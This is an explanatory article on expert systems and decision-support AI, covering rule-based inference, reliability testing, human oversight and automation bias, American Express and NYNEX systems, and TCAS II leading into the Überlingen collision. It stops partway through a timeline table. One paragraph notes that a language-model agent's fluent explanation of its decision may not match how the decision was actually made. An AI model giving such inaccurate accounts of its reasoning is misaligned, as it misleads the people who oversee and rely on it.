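# Expert systems and decision-support AI in finance, aviation and telecommunications: reliability and human oversight

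## What expert systems are and how their reliability and oversight are judged

An expert system is a computer program that reaches decisions in a narrow field by applying explicit rules taken from human experts. Researchers built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, for chemistry and medicine, and companies began buying them in the 1980s. A bank can use one to decide whether to approve a card purchase, and a telephone company can use one to work out which part of a faulty line needs a repair crew. Some act on their own conclusions, while others, called decision-support systems, recommend, rank or warn and leave the formal decision to a person.

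Stand-alone expert systems lost popularity in the 1990s. Spector (2022) explains in *Artificial intelligence* that software makers built the systems' functions into larger business packages, and some users came to prefer machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from data. This change left two older problems unsolved: how to tell whether such a system is right often enough, and what a person can do when it is wrong.

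### Rules, facts and inference

MYCIN, a program that a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, has the typical structure of an expert system. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the 1984 book that Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe edited about the project, divides an expert system into two main parts. The knowledge base holds the rules and facts, and the inference engine applies the rules to a case to derive a conclusion. Because the two are separate, an expert can change a rule without changing the engine's code. A company can also buy an engine with an empty knowledge base (a "shell") and add its own rules.

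The rules have an if-then form. Kingston (1987), in *Rule-Based Expert Systems and Beyond*, offered an audience of accountants one from the stock market: if a dealer has made more than 20 deals in a share today, and the price has moved by less than 3 pence, then conclude that the dealer is possibly breaching the Financial Services Act, and look into the commission on each deal. Four invented rules for authorising card purchases are enough to show how the parts work together:

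1. IF the amount is more than five times the cardholder's usual purchase AND the card is new to the shop's country, THEN the purchase is unusual.
2. IF the account is overdue AND the purchase is unusual, THEN refuse.
3. IF the account is not overdue AND the purchase is unusual, THEN refer the case to a member of staff.
4. IF the account is not overdue AND the purchase is not unusual, THEN approve.

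Suppose someone tries to buy a camera for £900 in Lisbon. The cardholder's usual purchase is £60, the card has never been used in Portugal, and the account is up to date. The engine compares these facts with the conditions of the rules. £900 is fifteen times £60 and the country is new, so both conditions of rule 1 hold and the rule "fires", adding "the purchase is unusual" to the engine's facts. That new fact meets one condition of rule 2 and one of rule 3. The account is not overdue, so rule 3 fires rather than rule 2, and the outcome is "refer".

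This is forward chaining, which works from the facts to whatever follows from them. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion. To test "refuse", the engine goes to rule 2, finds that the account is not overdue, and rejects that conclusion without looking at the amount. To test "refer", it goes to rule 3, which requires an unusual purchase. It then goes to rule 1 to check whether the purchase is unusual, and only at that point looks up the amount and the country. MYCIN worked mainly backward, which suits a program that gets its facts by questioning a doctor because it asks only questions relevant to the conclusion it is testing.

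If the cardholder complains, staff can explain the decision by listing the rules that fired: the amount was fifteen times the usual one, in a new country, on an account in good order. Small rule sets are also easy to extend, but this gets harder as they grow. The bank might add a fifth rule that approves any purchase in a country to which the cardholder has just bought a plane ticket. If the camera buyer had bought one, the engine would derive both "refer" and "approve", and it would need a way to choose between them. Spector describes one method, which gives each rule a confidence number and follows the rule with the highest. Kingston warned that in larger systems a new rule can have unexpected side-effects throughout the program.

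### Learned models and language-model agents

A learned model could do the same job although nobody had written any rules. Its developers collect past purchases, each marked with whether it proved fraudulent, and a fitting procedure adjusts the numbers in a formula until the outputs match the record as closely as possible. A very simple model (again with invented numbers) might compute

z = −4 + 0.1r + 1.5c + 2d

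where r is the amount divided by the usual purchase, c is 1 if the country is new and 0 otherwise, and d is 1 if the account is overdue and 0 otherwise. The estimated probability of fraud is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For the camera, r is 15, c is 1 and d is 0, so z is −1 and p is about 0.27. If the bank refers everything above 0.2 and refuses everything above 0.6, the outcome is again "refer". In a real model no expert would have chosen the 1.5 for a new country. It would have come out of the fitting.

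The difference shows on unfamiliar cases. Suppose the same cardholder buys a car at home for £24,000, which is 400 times the usual purchase, when the data contained nothing above 30 times. The formula still gives a z of 36 and a p of practically 1, so the bank refuses. No past case supports that near-certainty, but the output looks the same as a well-supported one. The four rules also do badly, but in the opposite direction. The country is not new, so rule 1 doesn't apply and the bank approves the purchase. But anyone who reads rule 1 can see why that happened and how to fix it.

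The reasons behind a learned model's output are still easy to state when it has only three weights. Working models can have thousands or millions of interacting weights, and listing them all would explain nothing to a customer. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, another chapter on the MYCIN project, reports that medical experts could easily examine and criticise individual rules. A critic cannot assess a single weight in a large model in the same way.

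Rules are less transparent than they look, though. A trace of fired rules shows a customer which rule applied, but not why the bank believes it. The words in a rule can also be vague. O'Leary and Kingston, in *Artificial Intelligence in Business II*, discuss a financial-planning rule that requires that the market "has followed an upward trend recently" and that the client manages his assets "carefully". "Recently" could mean this week or this year. Two advisers who interpret such words differently can get different advice from the same system for the same client.

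Language-model agents belong with the learned models. A language model is a learned model fitted to very large amounts of text, and an agent is a language model connected to tools (a customer database, a payments system, email) that it uses step by step to carry out a task. An agent can do anything its tools permit, which is a much wider range of outputs than "approve", "refuse" and "refer". It can also produce a fluent explanation on request, but that explanation is another output of the model and may not match how the decision was produced, so it cannot replace a trace of fired rules. Agents and hand-written rules can be combined. For example, a bank might let an agent collect a customer's documents but keep the spending limit in a hand-written rule.

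### Four questions about reliability

"Reliable" can mean several things, and good evidence that a system is reliable in one sense may be poor evidence in another. Assurance is the engineering term for the evidence and argument offered to show that a system is fit for its use.

*Verification* checks whether a system meets its specification. The four card rules fail this check because "overdue" and "unusual" can combine in four ways and the rules cover only three. An ordinary purchase on an overdue account matches no rule, so the engine ends without an answer. Large rule bases need software to find such faults, and O'Leary and Kingston point to automated methods for detecting rules that contradict each other. Verification is harder for a learned model because its specification is less complete. The specification can set the response time or the maximum share of false refusals, but it cannot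 list the right answer for every purchase, since a bank that could write such a list would not need to train a model on data.

*Is it accurate on real cases?* Accuracy on real cases is a large part of validation, which means checking that a system does what its users need under real conditions. O'Leary and Kingston use "validation" more narrowly, to mean testing a system against the original source of its expertise. Agreement with the expert is useful, but the expert may be wrong, and even a correct system may be of little use. Kingston mentions a Bank of America program that checked letters of credit for errors. It took longer to ask its questions than a person took to check by hand, so the bank used it mostly for training.

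For card purchases, the better test is what happened afterwards, although nobody can find out whether a refused purchase would have been honest. A single accuracy figure can also be badly misleading when the program is looking for something rare. If one purchase in a thousand is fraudulent, a program that approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. A program that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest purchases is far more useful, even though it is right only about 99% of the time. Out of 100,000 purchases, it flags 90 fraudulent ones and 999 honest ones, so the staff who review its flags see about eleven false alarms for every real case, which is bound to affect what they expect to find.

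*Does it fail safely outside its operational design domain?* The operational design domain is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work and for which its makers have tested it. For the card system, this might be purchases in shops by customers with at least a year of history. Outside those conditions the accuracy figures no longer apply, and safety depends on whether the system detects this and what it does next. A card system can easily refer the case to staff, but Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise automatic plant, pointed out that some processes cannot simply be stopped. An aircraft in the air, for example, must be stabilised. She also argued that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault hides it from the operator until it is beyond control.

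One test of reliability is whether a system stays accurate as conditions change, such as when prices rise, people shop differently, or thieves change their methods. An expert system's rules stay the same until someone rewrites them, which Spector counts among the disadvantages of such systems. A learned model can also become outdated because its weights reflect the period its data came from, and nobody can detect this by reading the weights. Developers can refit the model on newer data, but the result is in effect a new model, and the earlier test results apply only to the old one.

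### Three roles, and what oversight means in each

Human oversight covers the arrangements that let a person understand, question, overrule or stop a system. In practice, these arrangements depend mostly on what the system does with its conclusion.

When a system only advises, a person makes the decision and can override the advice by acting against it. Making this technically possible is easy, but the person also needs time, some information beyond what is on the screen, and enough standing to disagree. A clerk who has to justify overriding the advice in writing, but not accepting it, has a good reason to accept it.

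Other systems act unless someone stops them within a limited time, and how useful this veto is depends on how long the person has. Bainbridge made the same point about industrial plant. Manual shut-down is usable if the operator has several minutes to work out what is happening, but a process that fails within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. She thought that nobody should build such a process if engineers cannot provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

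When a system acts alone, no one can step in before a decision takes effect, so people have to oversee it earlier or later. Beforehand, they can limit what the system may decide or refuse to deploy it. Afterwards, they can sample its decisions, hear complaints, reverse mistakes and switch it off. This can work tolerably well for a declined card, since the customer can ring the bank and try again, but it is much less effective where the harm is immediate and permanent.

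One program can have more than one role. The four-rule system approves and refuses some cases by itself and refers the rest to a person to decide. A system's official role may also differ from its role in practice. If staff accept every recommendation, an advisory system is making the decisions.

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text as at 27 July 2026, requires providers to supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, monitor them, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt a system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state, which assumes that such a state exists. For remote biometric identification, at least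 two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. For other high-risk systems, the provider's duty is to *enable* oversight, "as appropriate and proportionate", and it can meet that duty in full even if the overseer never overrides anything.

### Automation bias and Bainbridge's ironies

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, without enough checking. It leads to two kinds of error. A clerk may see "refuse" on the screen and refuse, although the customer has just answered every security question correctly. Or a clerk who is supposed to watch an account may leave it alone while a thief makes a run of small purchases, because none of them triggers a warning. The AI Act, in the European Commission's text, defines the tendency as "automatically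 relying or over-relying on the output" of a system. This wording fits the first error better than the second, in which the system gave no output. Under the Act, overseers should be enabled to "remain aware" of the tendency, but whether awareness does much to reduce it has to be tested by experiment.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already given reasons to think that all this is the fault of the job itself rather than of laziness. Her examples came from process plants and flight decks. She argues that the designer regards the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove him. The designer automates what he can and leaves the operator the tasks that he cannot think how to automate, which may be "an arbitrary collection" with little thought given to supporting them. The main tasks left are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

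Taking manual control requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. A formerly experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may now be inexperienced. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over suddenly cannot do this. A manual take-over usually means that something is wrong, so an operator whose skills have faded needs more skill than average. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which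 later generations could not be expected to have.

Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge concluded from research on vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms can take over this task, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the organisation installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and now asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow them in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable, using the same judgement the computer was meant to improve on. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

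"Impossible" is probably too strong for some of the work in banks and telephone companies. A clerk who rings the cardholder learns something the system did not have, and can correct the system without being better at spotting fraud from the same data. A clerk who sees only the score and its input fields is much closer to the position Bainbridge described. Her argument is strongest where people almost never have to step in, since, as she recognised, operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice at thinking about the process. Staff who handle referred purchases all day will keep some of their skill, though they may lose their sense of what an ordinary purchase looks like.

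She proposed modest remedies. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators where that was impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

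*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) uses case studies from three fields that depend on complex technology to look for places where Bainbridge's ironies persist. A more recent blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies her argument to office work in which AI agents do the job and a human operator monitors them and may intervene if something goes wrong. Bainbridge described the same arrangement, with a plant controller in place of the language model. Her last irony also applies here: the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training the people who monitor them.

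## Two early expert systems in daily use: American Express credit authorisation and NYNEX telephone repair

Around 1990, American Express and the telephone company NYNEX gave expert systems work that trained staff had been doing. American Express used the Authorizer's Assistant to advise on card purchases, and NYNEX used MAX (Maintenance Administrator Expert) to work out where to send repair technicians. Both teams wrote their rules in the Automated Reasoning Tool (ART), a commercial package from Inference Corporation of Los Angeles. Nearly all the published figures on the two systems come from their builders, from Inference or from trade writers who relied on those sources, so it matters what each figure measured.

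### The Authorizer's Assistant

The main American Express card was a charge card, which customers paid off in full every month and which had no preset limit. A computer therefore could not simply refuse purchases that would take the balance over a limit, and the company had to judge whether the customer was likely to pay for each purchase. Its computers settled most purchases alone. Kingston (1989) explains in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that a purchase typically went to a human authoriser if the cardholder had not yet paid any earlier charges, or if the size or frequency of the purchases raised a suspicion of fraud.

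The Authorizer's Assistant did much of the authoriser's preparation. It fetched the cardholder's past transactions and other data from the company's computers. If more information would help, it suggested polite questions for the authoriser to ask the cardholder by telephone. It then applied rules based on the knowledge of experienced authorisers to reach several conclusions about the cardholder, which it combined into an assessment of creditworthiness and a recommendation to grant or decline the charge. Another screen listed the conclusions and briefly described the company policy behind each one, so the authoriser could see the reason for a rule, which a trace of fired rules does not show.

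The authoriser could override the recommendation, and sometimes had good reason to. The program could not use what a person could infer from the name of the shop or restaurant, or make allowances for someone who explained that it was winter and his wife had just had a premature baby.

In validation tests the program authorised 96.5% of transactions correctly, against an average of 85% for human authorisers, and it was usually much faster. Kingston, who thanks a member of Inference's staff for information, does not say who decided which authorisations were correct or how many cases were tested. If senior authorisers supplied the right answers, the result means that the program agreed with the kind of people whose knowledge it copied more often than ordinary authorisers did. That would be a gain in consistency, but it would not show which customers went on to pay.

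The comparison also leaves out the arrangement American Express actually used, in which an authoriser worked with the program's advice. For a rough calculation, suppose that every charge has one right answer, grant or decline, and that the program and the authoriser make their mistakes independently. Out of 1,000 charges, they would disagree on about 175, with the program right in about 145 of those cases and the authoriser in about 30. An authoriser who overrode the program at every disagreement would bring accuracy back down to 85%. If both tended to fail on the same hard cases, the authoriser would be right in even fewer of the disagreements. On these figures, an override helps only when the authoriser has a particular reason to think the program is missing something, such as the premature baby, rather than a general feeling that the advice looks wrong.

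Once the system was in full production, authorisers did not see every case it handled. Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson (1992), in *The Credit Assistant*, describe how the company's main authorisation system referred doubtful charges to the Authorizer's Assistant, which settled some itself and sent the rest to an authoriser with its advice. The three builders (two from American Express and one from Inference) list "referral reduction" among the main uses of such systems. They don't say whether the program could decline a charge by itself or only approve one. The difference matters to cardholders because a wrong approval mostly costs the company money, while an automatic refusal leaves the customer at the till with nobody to explain things to.

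The claims about savings are large and hard to check. The programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's reported that the system did the work of 700 authorisers and that estimated savings ran to tens of millions of dollars. Such a total could include both salaries and bad debts avoided, which would need different evidence. The magazine also mentions an earlier project that the company had abandoned because it was too broad, amid internal politics and complaints that the vendor had overpromised. The Authorizer's Assistant had a much narrower task, and the company already had experienced staff whose work the system could copy.

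### A second system for reviewing accounts

American Express studied why the Authorizer's Assistant had succeeded and applied the findings to other parts of the business. Its next system, the Credit Assistant, reviewed whole accounts instead of single purchases and went into use across the United States in December 1991. Statistical models related to modern credit scores picked out accounts that looked risky and queued them for a credit analyst. When the analyst opened a case, the program applied its rules to the customer's payments, purchases, income and credit bureau report. It then flagged anything notable and recommended an action, from another review in several weeks to cancelling the card.

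An account could remain under review for weeks, and many analysts might look at it, so the program had to take account of what they had already tried. If one analyst had telephoned the customer without success, the program helped the next decide whether to send a letter or fax, or ring again later. The program also applied state law, because a collection method that was legal in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine. Dzierzanowski and colleagues wrote that the program "guarantees" that the analyst complies with these laws. This claim is too strong for a system that mostly gave advice, and it assumes that somebody kept the legal rules correct and up to date.

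Before the Credit Assistant, an analyst needed an average of 22 mainframe transactions to resolve a case. With it, a single transaction could review the data, make notes on the account and produce the advice. Some of this saving came from showing the analyst less, because the rules selected which account information to display and in what order. The builders presented this as a cure for information overload, and analysts probably did have too much to read. But analysts were also supposed to judge the recommendation, mainly from facts that the same rules had selected. If the rules wrongly treated a fact as unimportant, they could leave it out of both the reasoning and the display.

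Linking the two systems created a similar problem. The Credit Assistant used the Authorizer's Assistant's evaluation of the account as one of its inputs. An analyst who saw unfavourable results for a customer from both programs might easily think they were independent, although the Credit Assistant's result depended partly on the other program's evaluation.

The Credit Assistant also had a control panel for managers. If the number of cases was unexpectedly high, a manager could give the program more authority to resolve certain cases without human involvement. This could make sense, since a tired analyst hurrying through a long queue may add very little, and managers could save their staff for difficult accounts. But it meant that the amount of human review depended partly on how many analysts were free, even though the program was no more accurate on busy days. Whether this did any harm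 would depend on which cases the managers released and how well the program handled them. The builders could have checked this with their software for testing the rules and measuring their effect on credit operations, but their paper gives no results from it.

### MAX and the telephone line

Telephone companies had already used expert systems for maintenance. Bell Labs' ACE (Automated Cable Expertise), from the early 1980s, analysed repair records to find cables that needed preventive maintenance. GTE's COMPASS analysed the maintenance messages that a telephone exchange printed out and suggested repairs to technicians.

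NYNEX, the parent company of New York Telephone and New England Telephone, built MAX to diagnose faults in the local loop, the part of the network between the local exchange (the "central office") and the customer's premises. Merz, Pazzani and Danyluk (1996), in *Tuning Numeric Parameters to Troubleshoot a Telephone-Network Loop*, describe the work MAX took over. When a customer rang to report a fault, a company representative wrote down the symptoms and started an automatic electrical test of the line, which took measurements such as the voltages and resistances between pairs of wires. The results went to a maintenance administrator, together with a rough diagnosis from an older rule-based program that used only a summary code from the test. The administrator then sent a technician to the central office, the cable or the customer's home, or asked for another test first.

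MAX used the detailed measurements and general information, such as the type of switching equipment on the line. It had more than 150 rules and could choose any of the administrator's four options, or send the case to a human administrator when it could not make a diagnosis.

One simplified rule compares a voltage reading with two thresholds. MAX sends a technician to the customer's home if the reading is at or above the higher threshold, holds the case for further testing if it is between the two, and sends someone to the cable if it is below both. Suppose (with invented numbers) that one office sets the thresholds at 20 and 12 volts. MAX would hold a reading of 15 for another test there, but would send out a cable crew in an office whose lower threshold is 16. NYNEX customised MAX this way, using one set of rules for all of New York and New England and letting each site set a number of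 values for itself.

MAX took the administrator's place in cases it could diagnose. People were still involved in difficult cases, but only if the rules flagged them as difficult. When MAX made a wrong diagnosis without flagging the case, the first person who could notice was often the technician, who arrived and found nothing to repair. This wasted a journey and left the customer waiting, but the company could then send someone else to the right place. MAX could not make the fault worse because, unlike some of today's network repair agents, it could not change the network.

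NYNEX began using MAX in 1990. Merz and colleagues report that it was fast and consistent and led to fewer wrong dispatches than the older program. They also say that even a 1% improvement in its performance could save a telephone company a significant amount of money, because it handled so many faults. This is an estimate of possible savings, not of what MAX had already saved.

### Measuring MAX against experts who disagreed

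To test MAX, NYNEX took 500 past fault reports from one region and had two to four experts diagnose each one. The experts saw the reports in the format maintenance administrators used every day. If four experts diagnosed a case and most of them agreed, the majority's answer counted as correct. In all other cases, Merz and colleagues accepted any answer an expert had given.

The experts disagreed so often that the average case had 1.84 acceptable answers out of five. Random guessing would therefore have been right 36.8% of the time, while MAX was right 66.2% of the time. The test used only part of MAX's rule base, because NYNEX regarded the full version as confidential, so the result does not mean that MAX sent a third of technicians to the wrong place. The researchers reported that in other NYNEX studies MAX generally did at least as well as experienced administrators, with accuracy as high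 as 95% depending on how the company measured it. Andrea Danyluk, one of the three researchers, had worked for NYNEX until 1994.

The experts' answers may also have been wrong. NYNEX had built MAX's first rules from the same kind of expertise, so the test was close to validation in O'Leary and Kingston's narrow sense. A diagnosis that matched an expert's could still send a technician to a working cable. The technician's findings would be the best check, but the researchers called the data for this problem particularly problematic. After looking at other sources, they settled on the experts as a reasonable starting point. The single score also counted an unnecessary referral to an administrator as the same kind of error as a wrong dispatch, though a referral takes a few minutes and a wrong dispatch can take up a technician's morning.

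The study mainly aimed to find better values for the adjustable numbers. The researchers wrote a program, Opti-Max, that replaced each number in turn with a random value, sometimes within 5% of the old one and sometimes anywhere between zero and double. It then ran the rules again on a set of training cases. Opti-Max kept the new value if MAX disagreed with the experts less often, kept it half the time if the result was the same, and restored the old value if the result was worse. The search ended after twelve rounds through all the numbers without an improvement. The researchers used up to 400 of the cases for training and the other 100 for testing, and averaged the results over 30 different splits.

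| Starting values | Agreement before tuning | Agreement after tuning on 400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own settings | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Settings from a different site | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Random values within 25% of the current ones | 63.2% | 72.0% |

Before tuning, the site's own settings were, surprisingly, less than two percentage points better than another site's and only three points better than random changes to the current values. Local adjustment by hand seems to have achieved very little, while tuning on just 100 cases raised the score from 66.2% to 71.7%. Part of this may be due to the incomplete rule base, since staff had chosen their settings for the full one. But Merz and colleagues say that MAX's developers and maintainers had not managed to tune it well. They explain that the numbers interact in ways that aren't obvious from individual rules. This limits the transparency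 of rule-based systems, because a person can understand every rule in MAX and still not know what raising one threshold will do.

### What the rules cost

The nine-member team that built the Credit Assistant included two business representatives and one from risk management, and the company's business analysts supplied the expertise. The system took 18 months from conception to deployment because, according to Dzierzanowski and colleagues, the team had to work out what the business required and get every operations centre in the country to agree. A good deal of the effort went into settling what the company's practice should be, whereas building an expert system is usually pictured as an engineer drawing out what one expert knows.

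Kingston describes a less expensive system, from the consultancy Robson Rhodes, that advised British employers on dismissing staff. Its developers needed only four person-months and a much cheaper package, and it had sold over 100 copies by mid-1988. It probably helped that much of the material was already written down as employment law.

American Express changed its lending policy several times while the Authorizer's Assistant was still in development, and Kingston credits ART's structure with making it easy to update the rules. Updates were harder after deployment. The builders of the Credit Assistant listed as one of its weaknesses that the company's mainframe release procedures made it difficult to change the knowledge base quickly. Even if an analyst could read a faulty rule and see how to correct it, the correction might have to wait.

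The Authorizer's Assistant nevertheless kept growing. After speaking to Marilyn Stark, the American Express director who led the system, the consultancy BIZRULES reported that it had more than 3,000 core rules and about 35,000 in all. A vendor told BIZRULES that the system had run continuously for 13 years and that five people maintained it, compared with 30 or 40 for a core system of that size at most companies. That would be about 7,000 rules per person. The vendor had an interest in giving a low number, and the count may leave out the business staff who decided what the rules should be.

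The work NYNEX had put into its existing rules was also a reason to keep them. The company had experimented with learned models for the same task, but Merz and colleagues explain why replacing MAX with one was unattractive. NYNEX had spent a lot of money connecting MAX to the computer systems in its maintenance centres, and its experts had spent a lot of time verifying the rules. Switching to a decision tree or neural network (two common kinds of learned model) would have meant repeating much of this work. The new model would probably also have differed considerably from site to site, giving people more to inspect.

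The researchers also tried a program called FOCL, which started from MAX's rules and used examples to add, delete or alter them. It was more accurate than a method that learned from the examples alone, but it produced a different set of rules for each site. Opti-Max changed only the numbers and kept the verified rules. This was a practical compromise, but new numbers can change which rule fires, so the experts' approval of the rules with the old numbers doesn't automatically carry over to the new ones.

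Opitz, Craven and Shavlik (1997), in *Using neural networks to automatically refine expert system knowledge bases*, reported that NYNEX was still using MAX. They argued that an effective learning algorithm in its place would be easier to update and to move between maintenance centres.

### Why most early systems fell out of use

Most early expert systems did not last as long as these two. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) used a telephone survey to find out what had happened to an important subset of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalogue. Most fell into disuse or were abandoned by their owners between 1987 and 1992, while about a third were still thriving.

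Gill's analysis suggests that many expert systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons, not because they failed to meet their technical or economic goals. Users did not accept a system, its developers left, the handover from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed. The American Express team seems to have understood the handover problem, since it included members of the department that would later maintain the Credit Assistant.

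*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a more favourable impression. It found records of 440 business expert systems in use and reported that many had cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds. The two surveys can both be right, because a paper about a successful system stays in print after the company has switched the system off, and few companies publish another paper to say so. Gill's method of revisiting the same systems several years later is much better for finding out how many survived.

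Inaccuracy could still have played a larger part than Gill's list of managerial causes suggests, especially towards the end of a system's life. Someone who helped to build a program may find it easier to blame a reorganisation than to admit that the program was bad. The categories also overlap. Users may reject a system because its advice is poor, and a rule base becomes less accurate if the people who understood it leave and nobody updates it.

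As a general explanation, though, it looks wrong. MAX agreed with experts in only about two-thirds of the test cases, although that figure may be too low for the full system, and NYNEX kept it for years. The Bank of America program for checking letters of credit failed at its original job because it was slower than a person. The Authorizer's Assistant faced a different threat. lemonodor's blog post *Authorization Assistance* (2003) reproduces a message from Jack Gray, who had worked on the system since the mid-1980s. American Express had asked its staff to reassess the whole application, and Gray expected pressure to rewrite it because it was in Lisp, a programming language popular in early AI research. He was asking other businesses that used Lisp for testimonials to show his management.

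## TCAS II and the Überlingen collision: when the machine and the controller disagree

An American Express authoriser who doubted the program's advice could phone the cardholder, but pilots whose collision-avoidance system contradicts the air traffic controller have about half a minute to decide which to follow. The right choice depends on what the other aircraft's crew does. On 1 July 2002, over southern Germany, one crew followed the system and the other followed the controller. Their aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

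Both aircraft carried TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), which works independently of controllers and ground radar. It is formally a decision-support system, because it issues an instruction and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. Like MAX, it applies hand-written rules with numerical thresholds.

### From transponder replies to an instruction

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers radar signals with the aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS II sends its own signals to the transponders around it. It works out the distance to each aircraft from the time the reply takes, reads the altitude in the reply, and uses successive replies to calculate how fast the gap is closing. The FAA (Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator) explains in its booklet on Version 7.1 of the system that alerts depend mainly on "tau", an estimate of the time left until the two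 aircraft are closest:

tau in seconds = 3,600 × distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots

Two aircraft flying towards each other at 450 knots have a closing speed of 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile per second. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") comes when tau, the estimated time to closest approach, falls below 48 seconds, here at a distance of 12 nautical miles. Pilots should then look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but should not manoeuvre yet. The resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate, comes at 35 seconds, or 8.75 nautical miles.

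Longer thresholds would give more protection but also cause more unnecessary alarms, so the thresholds are shorter at lower altitudes. TCAS II issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground. This limit applied in the 2025 collision over Washington.

Tau alone would miss some dangerous cases. Two aircraft closing at 20 knots would be only 0.2 nautical miles apart when tau reached 35 seconds, so at cruising altitudes TCAS II also treats any aircraft within 1.1 nautical miles as close enough. The two aircraft must also be about to reach the same altitude or already be within 700 feet vertically.

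Once both tests are met, the system projects an upward and a downward manoeuvre and compares the vertical gap each would leave at the closest point. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation otherwise. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the first system to choose a direction sends its choice to the other by data link, and the second must choose the opposite. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The crews don't need to speak to each other, or even know that the other aircraft has the system.

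The calculation assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and soon reaches a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot with 35 seconds' warning then moves the aircraft up or down by about 700 feet. If two crews start at the same altitude and both comply, they pass about 1,400 feet apart. If one ignores its advisory and stays level, they still pass about 700 feet apart. Doing the opposite of the advisory is far more dangerous than ignoring it, because both aircraft then climb or descend together and, at the same rate, the vertical gap is zero.

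### How engineers tested it

Piedmont Airlines flew a TCAS II prototype for about 900 hours in 1982, with the displays hidden from the pilots, and an improved version for about 1,200 hours in 1987, when pilots could act on the advisories. Developers also ran millions of computer simulations. The FAA reports that, according to its safety studies, TCAS II would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, although it would cause a few that would not otherwise have happened.

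This estimate depends on accurate altitude reports and on pilots responding as modelled in the software. Analysts had also concluded from radar data that in 90% of cases an aircraft would need to move less than 300 feet to resolve the conflict. They may have been right about the manoeuvre needed, but in service pilots often moved much further and disrupted the controllers' work, which was one reason for Version 7.0.

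### Zurich on the night of the accident

A Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew collided with a Boeing 757 carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed near Überlingen on Lake Constance. Controllers in Zurich were responsible for this part of German airspace. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), describes a control room that had lost several safeguards at once. The report gives times in UTC, two hours behind local time.

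Two controllers were on duty, but at about 21:15 one went to rest in a lounge, a practice management had tolerated on quiet nights for years. The other was then responsible for all of Zurich's airspace. When a delayed Airbus unexpectedly needed guidance to Friedrichshafen, he had to handle it from a second workstation on a different radio frequency, rolling his chair between the two.

Technicians were also reorganising the airspace sectors in the computers that night. Their work put the radar display into a fallback mode that did not show visual warnings of conflicts between aircraft, and no one had explicitly told the controllers this. The main telephone system was off from 21:23 and the backup had a fault. The controller tried seven times to ring Friedrichshafen about the Airbus but could not get through. Two extra staff were there because of the technical work, but he did not know what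 their tasks were.

At 21:33:24, 128 seconds before the collision, a conflict alarm alerted controllers in Karlsruhe, across the German border, to the danger. They tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. In theory they could have warned the pilots on the international emergency frequency, but their rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they couldn't reach. Zurich's main telephone system was technically available again by 21:34:37, but the controller received no notice and did not answer the calls that then came in.

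Johnson's *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (2004), written for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, criticised the investigators for giving little attention to how an organisation should assess the risks of such technical work beforehand. The criticism is fair. One controller might have coped with a working alarm and telephone, and two might have coped without them, so someone needed to consider the staffing and the maintenance together.

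### The last fifty seconds

The BFU reconstructed the end of both flights from the cockpit recorders, the radar data and the radio recordings.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Controller starts instructing the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | Pilot starts to descend; "climb" advisory at the same moment | "Descend" advisory | |
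| 21:34:58 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend | |
| 21:34:59 | Copilot points out the "climb" advisory; instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | | |
| 21:35:00 | | | Computer generates an audible conflict alert, which nobody hears |
| 21:35:02 | Pilot pulls back; the descent stops getting steeper | | |
| 21:35:03 | | | Controller repeats the instruction |
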